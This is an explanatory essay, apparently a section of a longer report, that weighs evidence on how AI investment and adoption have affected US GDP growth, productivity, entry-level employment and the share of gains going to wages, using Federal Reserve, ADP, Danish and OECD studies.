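AI can raise a country's growth in two ways that people often confuse. Companies can build data centres, which counts towards GDP straight away as investment, whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. People can also use AI to produce more per hour, which is step 1 of the thesis. Investment in AI has clearly added to American growth since 2025. Productivity has grown well too, but there is little evidence that AI is the reason.

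### Growth from building data centres

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made $412 billion of capital investments in 2025, equal to 1.3 percent of US GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). That total includes some warehouses and some data centres abroad. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that American investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

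Torsten Slok of Apollo calculates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to GDP over the last three quarters, or 65 percent of total growth of roughly 2 percent (Slok (2026), in *The Daily Spark*). He notes that his figure does not subtract imports. That matters because GDP covers only what a country produces itself:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

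Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on servers assembled in Mexico. Statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. The subtraction only removes foreign production that the investment figure included, so buying the servers doesn't reduce GDP.

Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen do a similar calculation for the whole economy in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. The table shows the example beside their results for two quarters, taken from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

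| | Example | Late 2025 (Q4) | Early 2026 (Q1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | +$100 million | +0.75 points | +1.18 points |
| Imported equipment | −$60 million | −0.61 points | −0.45 points |
| Effect on GDP or its growth | +$40 million | +0.14 points | +0.73 points |

Imports offset four-fifths of the contribution in one quarter and less than two-fifths in the next. Timing may explain part of the difference. If a server arrives in December and its owner installs it in February, it can count as an import in one quarter and as investment in the next. An average over several quarters is therefore more reliable.

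Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the five companies increased their spending from 1.3 to about 2 percent of GDP, they would add roughly 0.65 percentage points to growth that year, before subtracting imports. If they spent the same amount the next year, they would add nothing, and if they cut spending back to the old level, they would subtract what they had added. A building boom can therefore raise growth for a few years, but a lasting increase requires the rest of the economy to become more productive.

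### Whether the net effect in 2025 was near zero

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 without investment in information-processing equipment and software (Fortune, 2025). Those two categories accounted for 92 percent of growth. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, later said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo. His reason, quoted in Futurism, was that the United States imports most of the equipment.

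*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a January 2026 accounting paper by three Bank of Italy economists (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga), supports neither extreme. In the first quarter of 2025, technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to growth before subtracting imports, but only about 0.3 points after. Its net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. The paper puts the net contribution at around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, although its quarterly figures imply closer to 15 percent. Consumer spending contributed more in each of the three quarters.

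Adding the Federal Reserve economists' 0.14 points for the last quarter gives an average of about 0.3 points for 2025. This figure is rough because the two methods differ, but Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* gives a similar 0.4. Morningstar objects that the zero estimate leaves out data-centre buildings, their non-computing equipment and the AI services that count as investment. Hatzius's "basically zero" is therefore probably too low, and Furman's 92 percent is far too high as a measure of what AI investment added to American production.

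Official figures may also miss some of that production. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made abroad. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make in Taiwan and an American company pays $30,000 for it. Most of the price covers American design and profit. If statisticians subtract the full $30,000 as an import, they also need to record Nvidia's share as an export, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may miss some of that share. In September 2025, Goldman Sachs itself estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the American economy since 2022, but that measured GDP included only $45 billion of it, according to Fortune (2025).

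By 2026, the contribution net of imports was harder to dismiss. The Dutch bank ING estimates that technology investment accounted for 50 percent of US GDP growth over the year to the second quarter, counting all information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction. Counting only computers and software lowers the share to 44 percent, and subtracting net imports lowers it further to 36 percent.

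None of these calculations estimates how much the economy would have grown without AI. Some of the electricians and builders who work on data centres would have built something else. Rainey reports that data centres displaced home building in the third quarter of 2026, when residential investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that the boom has also raised the prices of memory chips and software enough to push up overall inflation. If the central bank raises interest rates in response, other firms and households will borrow and spend less. But rising share prices have encouraged households to spend more, which these calculations also leave out.

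Data centres can keep adding to GDP after construction ends, because their owners sell computing. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million, including its share of the building. It rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. On these figures, a year's rent would be about 1.5 to 2.2 times the original investment.

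The share of those sales that counts in GDP depends on who buys the service. A household's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption. A car maker's subscription is an input, like the flour a bakery buys, so it raises GDP only if the car maker produces more with it. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that customers pay advertised prices, every rack is in use and final users buy most of the output.

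### What the productivity figures say

On 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in private businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, revised up from its first estimate of 3.6 percent a month earlier. Growth over the year to the third quarter was 2.4 percent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), compared with 2.1 percent in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

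The table compares the first growth estimate for each recent quarter with a later one. The estimates are annualised, meaning they show what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

Annualising makes small errors look large. Productivity rose about 1.2 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, which becomes 4.9 percent at an annual rate. If statisticians later revise a quarter's output up by 0.3 percent, the annualised growth rate rises by more than a percentage point. The third-quarter productivity figure rose in a similar way after the government raised its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent.

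Errors in hours matter just as much. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters in 2024 and 2025, which raised measured productivity although its output estimates had not changed. Productivity also moves with sales. A restaurant that serves more customers with the same staff in a busy summer has higher output per hour without having found a better way of working.

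Productivity growth over a full year is a better guide than a single quarter's annualised rate. The first estimate of annualised growth for the third quarter of 2025 was 4.9 percent, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth from a year earlier at 1.9 percent. For 2025 as a whole, productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*.

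These are good figures by recent standards. Productivity grew about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4 percent a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. An increase of about one percentage point that lasts several years is substantial. But growth over the latest year was also 2.4 percent, so it has not yet clearly sped up again as AI models have become much more capable.

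### Why productivity picked up

In February 2026, the US government cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the economy had kept growing with much less labour than anyone had realized. He estimated that productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025, according to Carrigan in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying*. Brynjolfsson concluded that the country was entering the "harvest phase" of AI, when earlier investment starts to raise productivity, as the J-curve predicts.

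Some of his evidence has since weakened. He relied on GDP growth of 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but the revised figures that Truflation reports show business output growing only 1.5 percent. The official productivity figure for the year is also lower than his, although productivity grew 2.5 percent between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, which is close to his figure. The larger problem is that productivity rises whenever the same output takes fewer hours, whatever the cause.

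Even economists who share his optimism disagree about which kind of AI is responsible. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, geekway writes that Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Chad Syverson, thinks the gains come from the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is too new to affect national statistics.

In their Federal Reserve staff paper, published in November 2026, Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues still expect large and lasting gains eventually. They did most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

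The timing supports them. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022 and firms needed time to put it to use, so it cannot explain an increase in productivity growth that began in 2022 or early 2023. However, AI could have sustained the faster growth later, as the original cause faded. Morningstar suggests that a shortage of workers led firms to invest in saving labour. That pressure would have eased as hiring slowed.

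Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist of the payments company Stripe, offers another explanation in Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026). He finds that total factor productivity has hardly changed, and that output per hour has risen because firms use their existing equipment more. His examples include a factory running longer and a hotel filling more rooms. They also include fuller use of AI chips that companies have already paid for, so AI may still explain part of the rise.

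Slok calls AI the number one source of American growth, yet he also wrote Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data*. Both can be true, because companies' spending on AI can add to growth even when the data show no productivity gains from using it.

A modest gain from AI would be hard to detect. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37 percent of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. If each of them got 3 percent more done per hour, output per hour in the whole economy would be about 1.1 percent higher. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.4 percentage points a year. That gain would be valuable, but ordinary revisions to a single quarter's growth figure are larger.

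### Comparing industries

If AI has raised productivity, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use AI most. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by AI exposure. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups stayed fairly steady. Tedeschi likewise found that the sectors that use AI most were already growing faster before the pandemic.

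The Kansas City Fed compared productivity growth across industries from late 2023 to mid-2025. Productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 points higher. Differences in AI use accounted for 19 percent of the variation in productivity growth between industries, but only 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. For example, manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although a smaller share of manufacturers used AI.

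Verschuere and Cameron report a much stronger connection in a 2026 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. They estimate each sector's exposure to AI as the share of its work that AI could complete from start to finish, which ranges from about 12 percent in construction to 68 percent in information, technology and finance. The most exposed sectors are now 11 percentage points more productive than before 2022, and exposure explains about 70 percent of the variation in productivity gains between sectors. They estimate that output is $642 billion above its pre-2022 trend. They also find 2.9 million fewer jobs in the most exposed sectors than the pre-pandemic trend would imply, mainly because employers hired less.

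The calculation attributes too much to AI. It compares actual results with a continuation of an earlier trend, so anything else that affected office-based sectors after 2022 can look like an effect of AI. For example, software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, which would have raised output per worker without any new technology. The calculation also uses an earlier baseline for jobs than for output, so the missing jobs may include some that disappeared in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

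The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. An extra $642 billion is about 2 percent of GDP, or roughly half of the pickup in productivity since 2022. AI would have had to add around 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth in its first few years, when most firms hardly used it. Aghion and Bunel predicted only slightly more per year over a decade of adoption.

The comparison also mixes producing AI with using it. According to the Kansas City Fed, productivity gains in the information sector have shifted towards data processing and publishing, and those in professional services come largely from computer systems design. Many companies in these industries sell cloud computing, software or help with AI. When demand for AI rises, a cloud company can sell much more computing without hiring many people, so its output per worker rises even if none of its staff use AI. A high correlation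 with exposure could therefore partly reflect the investment boom.

Verschuere and Cameron could check their method by repeating it for an earlier period, such as 2015–2019, and comparing that period with the trend before it. If exposure to today's AI also predicted productivity gains in those years, the method would be detecting something other than generative AI. They disclose that they work for a trading firm that may own shares in AI companies, but their data are public, so other researchers can run this test.

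### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The most useful comparison would be between firms that began using AI heavily at different times. If productivity rose at each firm soon after it adopted AI, and had not already been rising faster there than at other firms, AI would be a likely cause. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI are not enough, because they can count a firm where one employee uses a chatbot the same as a firm that has automated half its paperwork.

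Industry figures could help show whether AI is raising productivity if researchers left out the companies that build and sell it. Soto and colleagues recommend watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between the industries most and least exposed to AI. The gap would be better evidence if it widened because of businesses that use AI, such as insurers and accountants, rather than cloud companies.

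Total factor productivity (TFP) would help to test Tedeschi's explanation. Once economists adjust for equipment use, TFP should rise if AI lets the same people and machines produce more, but barely rise if firms are mainly using their equipment for longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* gives industry figures for 2025, but one year is too short to establish a new trend.

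Even these data could miss gains in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to draft the same contract for half the price, and statisticians do not fully adjust for the price cut, the firm appears to produce less. The gain would go to its client, perhaps in another industry.

A slowdown in data-centre construction would be another test. If companies stopped increasing their spending, the boost to GDP from investment would end within a year or so. If productivity still grew well above its old rate for several years afterwards, especially in industries that use AI without selling it, Brynjolfsson's explanation would be much more convincing.

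## Whether AI has changed employment so far

Jobless growth means that an economy's output rises while employment does not. The United States came close to it in 2026, when the economy kept expanding but employers almost stopped adding jobs. AI and a shrinking supply of workers are both possible reasons. Researchers who have looked for an effect of AI on employment have found it mostly among people starting their careers, and some have found none.

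### The American job market in late 2026

US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The government also revised its September and October figures down by a total of 78,000 jobs. September's gain shrank from 60,000 to 3,000 (Money Tracker Daily, 2026, *Jobs Report*).

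A loss of 6,000 is too small to mean much, since the monthly figure has a margin of error of more than 100,000. The change over a year is more reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* (2026) came out before the revisions, which lower the increase to about 807,000, or roughly half a percent of all payroll jobs.

The separate survey of households suggests that employment fell slightly. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro 2026) reports that unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in the year to November, and that the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 to 6.9 million. But Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the same year. If both figures are right, about 100,000 fewer people had a job, because the fall in unemployment accounts for only 0.9 million of that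 decline. Growth was therefore jobless by the household count and nearly jobless by the payroll count. The household figures depend on population estimates that the government revises every January, so the difference between the two counts may not mean much.

Unemployment therefore fell because people left the labour force, not because more of them found work. Participation was 61.8 percent in November, down from 62.6 percent in 2025. Average hourly wages rose 3.0 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7 percent less than a year earlier.

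Economists disagreed about these figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and said the country was stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation, in which workers keep their jobs but people without one struggle to get hired.

### Slow job growth from a shortage of workers

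The number of jobs an economy must add to keep unemployment steady depends on how fast its labour force grows:

jobs needed per month ≈ yearly growth of the labour force × (1 − unemployment rate) ÷ 12

The table applies this to a country with 275 million adults, about as many as the United States. At the start, 62 percent of them are in the labour force and 4 percent of the labour force is unemployed.

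| Growth in the number of adults | Change in participation | Jobs needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | none | about 136,000 |
| 0.3% a year | none | about 41,000 |
| 0.3% a year | −0.2 points a year | about zero |

Lower immigration moves a country from the top row to the middle one. Ageing moves it to the bottom row, because retired people still count as adults. In that row, unemployment stays the same in a month with no new jobs, and this can happen without any employer using AI.

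Both changes are under way in the United States. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported that a sudden reversal in unauthorized immigration was affecting employment growth. Bill Adams of Fifth Third Commercial Bank told Newsweek that ageing and immigration mean the country needs fewer new jobs to stay at full employment. The Congressional Budget Office reasons similarly, and expects only 31,000 new jobs a month in 2027, with unemployment at 4.5 percent.

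A shortage of workers can't be the whole explanation. If employers were competing for scarce workers, pay should have risen faster, but an economist quoted by Carbonaro notes that wage growth was the slowest since May 2021. Employers' demand for labour must have weakened as well. Weak demand may also have kept some people out of the labour force, such as graduates who stayed in education because nobody offered them a job. National totals can't separate these causes, so researchers compare workers whose jobs AI could affect with those whose jobs it could not.

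### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most influential of these comparisons, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. It divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure, which measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose 10 percent in the other three.

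0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

This gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not because they fired more of them. Young workers already in those jobs left or lost them less often than before.

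The best evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's data on whether users in each line of work ask its Claude models to do tasks for them or to help them do the tasks. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task, but not in the same way where it mostly helped. Higher interest rates or poor schooling would not obviously produce that difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what beginners have, than knowledge gained through practice.

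Government records show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) sorts combinations of industry and state by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired less. But hiring dropped immediately, and few firms had found a use for ChatGPT by the first months of 2023. Either employers held back in anticipation, or something else was already reducing hiring.

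A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), looks at college subjects instead of occupations. Among new graduates of the most exposed subjects, employment dropped by 5 percentage points at first and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The ADP data show little change in base pay, but both results can be right because the ADP figures cover people who got a job in an exposed occupation. They leave out a computer science graduate who ended up working in a shop.

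In January 2026, Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed also found a link between AI exposure and falling employment, but only for younger workers. Their figure for young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell from 16.4 percent in 2022 to 15.5 percent in 2025, according to Courier Texas. Most of the decline came from fewer people moving directly into a job from outside the labour force, as students do when they graduate. Layoffs contributed little, and unemployed people in these fields were not finding jobs much more slowly. This helps explain why the effect on national unemployment has been slight, since graduates who stay in education instead of looking for work don't count as unemployed.

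### Other reasons for weak entry-level hiring

Several other things happened at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. A change in American tax law in 2022 stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development straight away, which made programmers more expensive.

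Brynjolfsson and colleagues test some of these explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in other ways. The table shows how much more slowly young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. These estimates come from firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
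| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates hardly matter in this comparison, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. The measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it could miss start-ups that stopped hiring programmers when interest rates rose. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which is hard to explain if they caused it.

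To account for overhiring and the tax change, Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and, separately, all computer occupations. The results barely changed. They also checked whether exposed occupations were only losing what they had gained in the pandemic. Young people's employment in these occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below its level before the rise.

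None of these tests covers tariffs. Tariffs raise costs most for manufacturers, builders and shops, where fewer jobs are exposed to AI, so their direct effect should have narrowed the gap. But uncertainty about trade could have widened it. When firms of every kind put off hiring, people looking for their first job suffer most, and many exposed occupations recruit mainly new graduates. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against this explanation.

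Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining 8 points are statistically indistinguishable from zero. If something other than AI has reduced demand for graduates, such as the pandemic's damage to their schooling, the adjusted figure is the better one. But AI is good at what people learn at university, and if it reduces demand for graduates for that reason, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The true figure could lie anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted ones.

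The 19 percent gap also doesn't apply to the whole country. For 2022 to 2024, the ADP data show a 13-point gap between the most and least exposed occupations, while a nationally representative Census Bureau survey shows 2 points. The two sources are close in finance, information and professional services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. Young people's relative employment has probably fallen in office industries, but the size of the national effect is very uncertain.

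### Danish firms that use AI and firms that do not

If AI were behind the decline, firms that use it should have cut back on young workers more than firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared AI chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Interest rates and other national conditions affected both groups, so most of their influence cancels out.

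The estimates rule out average effects of more than 2 percent on chatbot users' earnings or hours. Employment of young people fell in several occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

Humlum and Vestergaard also calculate how much of the decline AI could account for at most. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots. The largest fall in the young workers' share of jobs that is consistent with the data is a third of a percentage point at each of them:

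0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The actual share fell by about 0.6 points, so firms' adoption of chatbots could explain at most a quarter of it.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for weak entry-level hiring, but it has two limitations. Firms that had not adopted chatbots may have stopped hiring beginners because they expected to need fewer of them soon. AI would then have reduced hiring at both kinds of workplace, and comparing them would not show the effect. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents could complete much work without help, and the American gap has widened since then.

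### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has studied whether American workers are moving between occupations unusually fast. One measure is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. For example, if an economy of 100 people goes from 10 clerks and 10 nurses to 7 clerks and 13 nurses, and nothing else changes, that share is 3 percent. In an article for Brookings, the Budget Lab's researchers examined the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found broad stability. According to Briefly's summary of a Fortune article, people in jobs highly exposed to AI were also not staying unemployed for longer than before.

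This is compatible with the ADP findings. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would come to about 1 percent of total employment. A change that small, spread over three and a half years, would hardly alter the mix of occupations. The Budget Lab's method is good for ruling out mass displacement, but it can't detect a fall in employment confined to beginners.

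In their Federal Reserve paper, Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as "small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still ahead. A review for Brookings calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems too dismissive now that payroll records, tax-based government data and graduate earnings all show signs of such harm, although none of them proves that AI is the cause.

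### What employers report

In a 2026 survey published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, chief financial officers expected AI to cut about 0.4 percent of jobs that year. In an economy of 160 million workers, that would be about 640,000 jobs. American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so a loss of that size would be easy to miss in national figures. The forecasts also cover only existing firms, so they leave out hiring by new companies. Humlum and Vestergaard cite another 2026 employer survey, by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, which found that firms had widely adopted generative AI but saw only limited effects on employment.

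Counts of announced layoffs give much smaller numbers. The recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas collects the reasons American employers give for job cuts. According to *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*, employers attributed 17,375 job cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 208,227 to economic conditions and 293,753 to DOGE, the government's cost-cutting programme.

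These counts can exaggerate the role of AI. A chief executive who overhired in 2021 would rather tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient than admit a mistake. Critics call this "AI washing". A company may also cut staff to pay for AI, not because AI can do their work.

The counts can also be too low. Blaming AI can anger staff and politicians, so a company may prefer to cite restructuring. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs in a few months from October 2025, during a big push into AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to Briefly. More importantly, a firm that stops recruiting graduates doesn't announce a layoff. If AI reduces employment mainly through hiring, as the ADP data suggest, layoff counts would miss most of the effect even if employers were honest.

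Records of unemployment claims avoid the problem of motives. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of California by Benjamin Hyman and others, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. This is an exception to the general pattern of slower hiring rather than more layoffs, and California has an unusually large technology industry.

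### Jobs that AI has created

The clearest job gains are in building data centres and making their equipment. In November 2026 construction added 8,000 jobs and manufacturing added 13,000 (Carbonaro gives 8,000), which Rainey links to investment in AI. Gains this small could easily be noise, and they include jobs at factories and building sites that have nothing to do with AI. Most of the money for a data centre goes on chips and servers, many of them imported, so the investment creates few jobs for its size, and some of those replace jobs in home building.

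Health care has created far more jobs, adding an average of 30,000 a month over the previous year, more than two-fifths of all payroll growth. An ageing population explains this growth much better than AI does.

AI has also created new work inside existing jobs. In Denmark, about 8 percent of chatbot users said they had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. The share rose to 17 percent where employers actively promoted it. Among all users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. The new tasks are early signs of the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks raise demand for labour. But a lawyer can spend an hour a day checking AI drafts without the firm hiring anyone else, and total hours at these workplaces did not change.

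### Whether firms hire and lost jobs come back

According to step 3, more productive firms sell more and hire. There is little sign of this yet outside the companies that build AI and its infrastructure. Danish workplaces that promoted chatbots neither grew nor shrank relative to others. In the American data, employment of experienced workers rose slightly faster in occupations where AI mostly helps people, as Huang would expect. But employment of beginners fell in occupations where AI mostly does the work itself, so these results don't support a general rule that AI leads to hiring.

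Step 4 is the claim that jobs lost in one place reappear elsewhere, and the ADP data allow a rough test of it for young people. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the decline in exposed occupations reduced total employment of people aged 22 to 25 by about 6 percent. Growth in other occupations raised it by about 4 percent, offsetting roughly two-thirds of the loss. One growing occupation is home health aide, where young workers have gained more jobs than any other age group (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). However, much of that growth would have happened without AI, and the work usually pays less than the office job a graduate had hoped for. Small new firms, few of which are in the ADP sample, may also have hired some of the missing workers.

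Step 4 has hardly been tested for experienced workers. Those in exposed occupations have kept their jobs, so they have not yet needed new ones. The evidence also comes from a period when AI was weaker than what firms can now buy. The Danish data end in 2024 and the ADP data in June 2026, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November. If AI starts to replace experienced workers too, employment among those in exposed occupations should fall relative to employment among other experienced workers, as has already happened with beginners.

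## Growth that most workers do not share in

Even if AI raises output and leaves everyone in work, step 5 of the thesis could still fail. Most working-age households live mainly on wages, so they share in growth only if pay rises too. For about half a century, the pay of typical American workers has risen much more slowly than productivity, and economists disagree about how much of the gap is due to technology.

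### Why pay can lag behind productivity

Suppose 10 warehouse workers ship 1,000 parcels a day. The owner buys robots that ship another 1,000 on their own, so output per worker doubles from 100 parcels to 200. But an eleventh worker would still add only 100 parcels, so the owner has no reason to pay workers more. If the owner had instead bought equipment that let each worker ship 200 parcels, an eleventh worker would add 200, and employers competing for workers would bid wages up.

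Wages follow the output that one more worker adds, which economists call the marginal product of labour. Labour productivity is the average output per worker, so it doubles in both cases. An AI system that completes tasks by itself resembles the robots, while one that helps people resembles the better equipment.

The table gives an example of this, in which output rises by 20 percent while the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent.

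| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Labour share | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Workers' income | 60 | 60 | none |
| Capital owners' income | 40 | 60 | +50% |

If the number of workers stays the same, their average pay has not risen. If the labour share had fallen below 50 percent, workers would have become poorer even though GDP grew by a fifth. Workers who own shares, for example through a pension fund, get some of the owners' gain, but rich households own most shares.

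### The gap since the 1970s

In the United States, pay and productivity rose together for about three decades after the Second World War, but then pay began to grow more slowly than productivity. The Economic Policy Institute calculates that output per hour rose about 62 percent between 1979 and 2020, while the hourly pay of ordinary employees rose about 18 percent after inflation.

Economists can split such a gap into parts. Median pay is the pay of the worker in the middle, and it rises faster than average pay only if inequality falls:

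growth in median pay ≈ growth in output per hour + growth in the labour share − growth in the ratio of average to median pay − (consumer price inflation − inflation in the price of output)

Researchers have long disputed how to adjust for prices when comparing pay with productivity, as they have for British wages during the Industrial Revolution. American output prices have risen more slowly than consumer prices, partly because they include machinery and computers, which have become much cheaper. If the difference is half a point a year, a 22 percent gap opens between productivity and real pay over forty years, even if workers receive the same share of income. Figures for wages alone also leave out health insurance, which employers have provided as a growing part of compensation.

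In 2008 the Harvard economist Martin Feldstein found that average pay, including benefits, had grown almost as fast as productivity between 1970 and 2006 when pay and output were adjusted with the same price index. This is good evidence against the view that owners took nearly all the growth. But households pay consumer prices, and average pay can rise because lawyers and executives earn more.

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers studied why median pay grew more slowly than productivity from 1973 to 2016. By their estimate, the median worker would have earned about 33 percent more by 2016 if median pay had grown as fast as average pay, but only 4 to 8 percent more if average pay had kept up with productivity. Inequality among workers therefore held down median pay far more than the division of income between workers and owners did.

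The labour share became more important later. OECD economists found that between 1995 and 2013 American productivity grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster than median pay, and that the falling labour share explained 0.6 of those points. In Japan it explained nearly all of the gap. But in about a third of the 24 countries they studied, median pay grew at least as fast as productivity. Those countries had access to the same computers, so technology alone can't have determined who received the gains.

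The OECD gives technology a large role in the decline of the labour share. It estimates that cheaper equipment, whose price fell by about 9 percent relative to other output between 1995 and 2013, lowered the share by about 1.7 percentage points, and that the growth of international supply chains lowered it by about 0.6. Other economists emphasize weaker unions or the rise of a few very profitable companies with small wage bills.

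Stansbury and Summers tested the technology explanation by checking whether the gap widened more when productivity grew faster. They found that it did not, and that an extra percentage point of productivity growth came with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median pay. This is some of the best historical evidence for step 5, because it suggests that productivity gains reached typical workers while other forces held their pay down. However, the test could miss a slow effect of technology, and machines in those decades still required many people to work with them.

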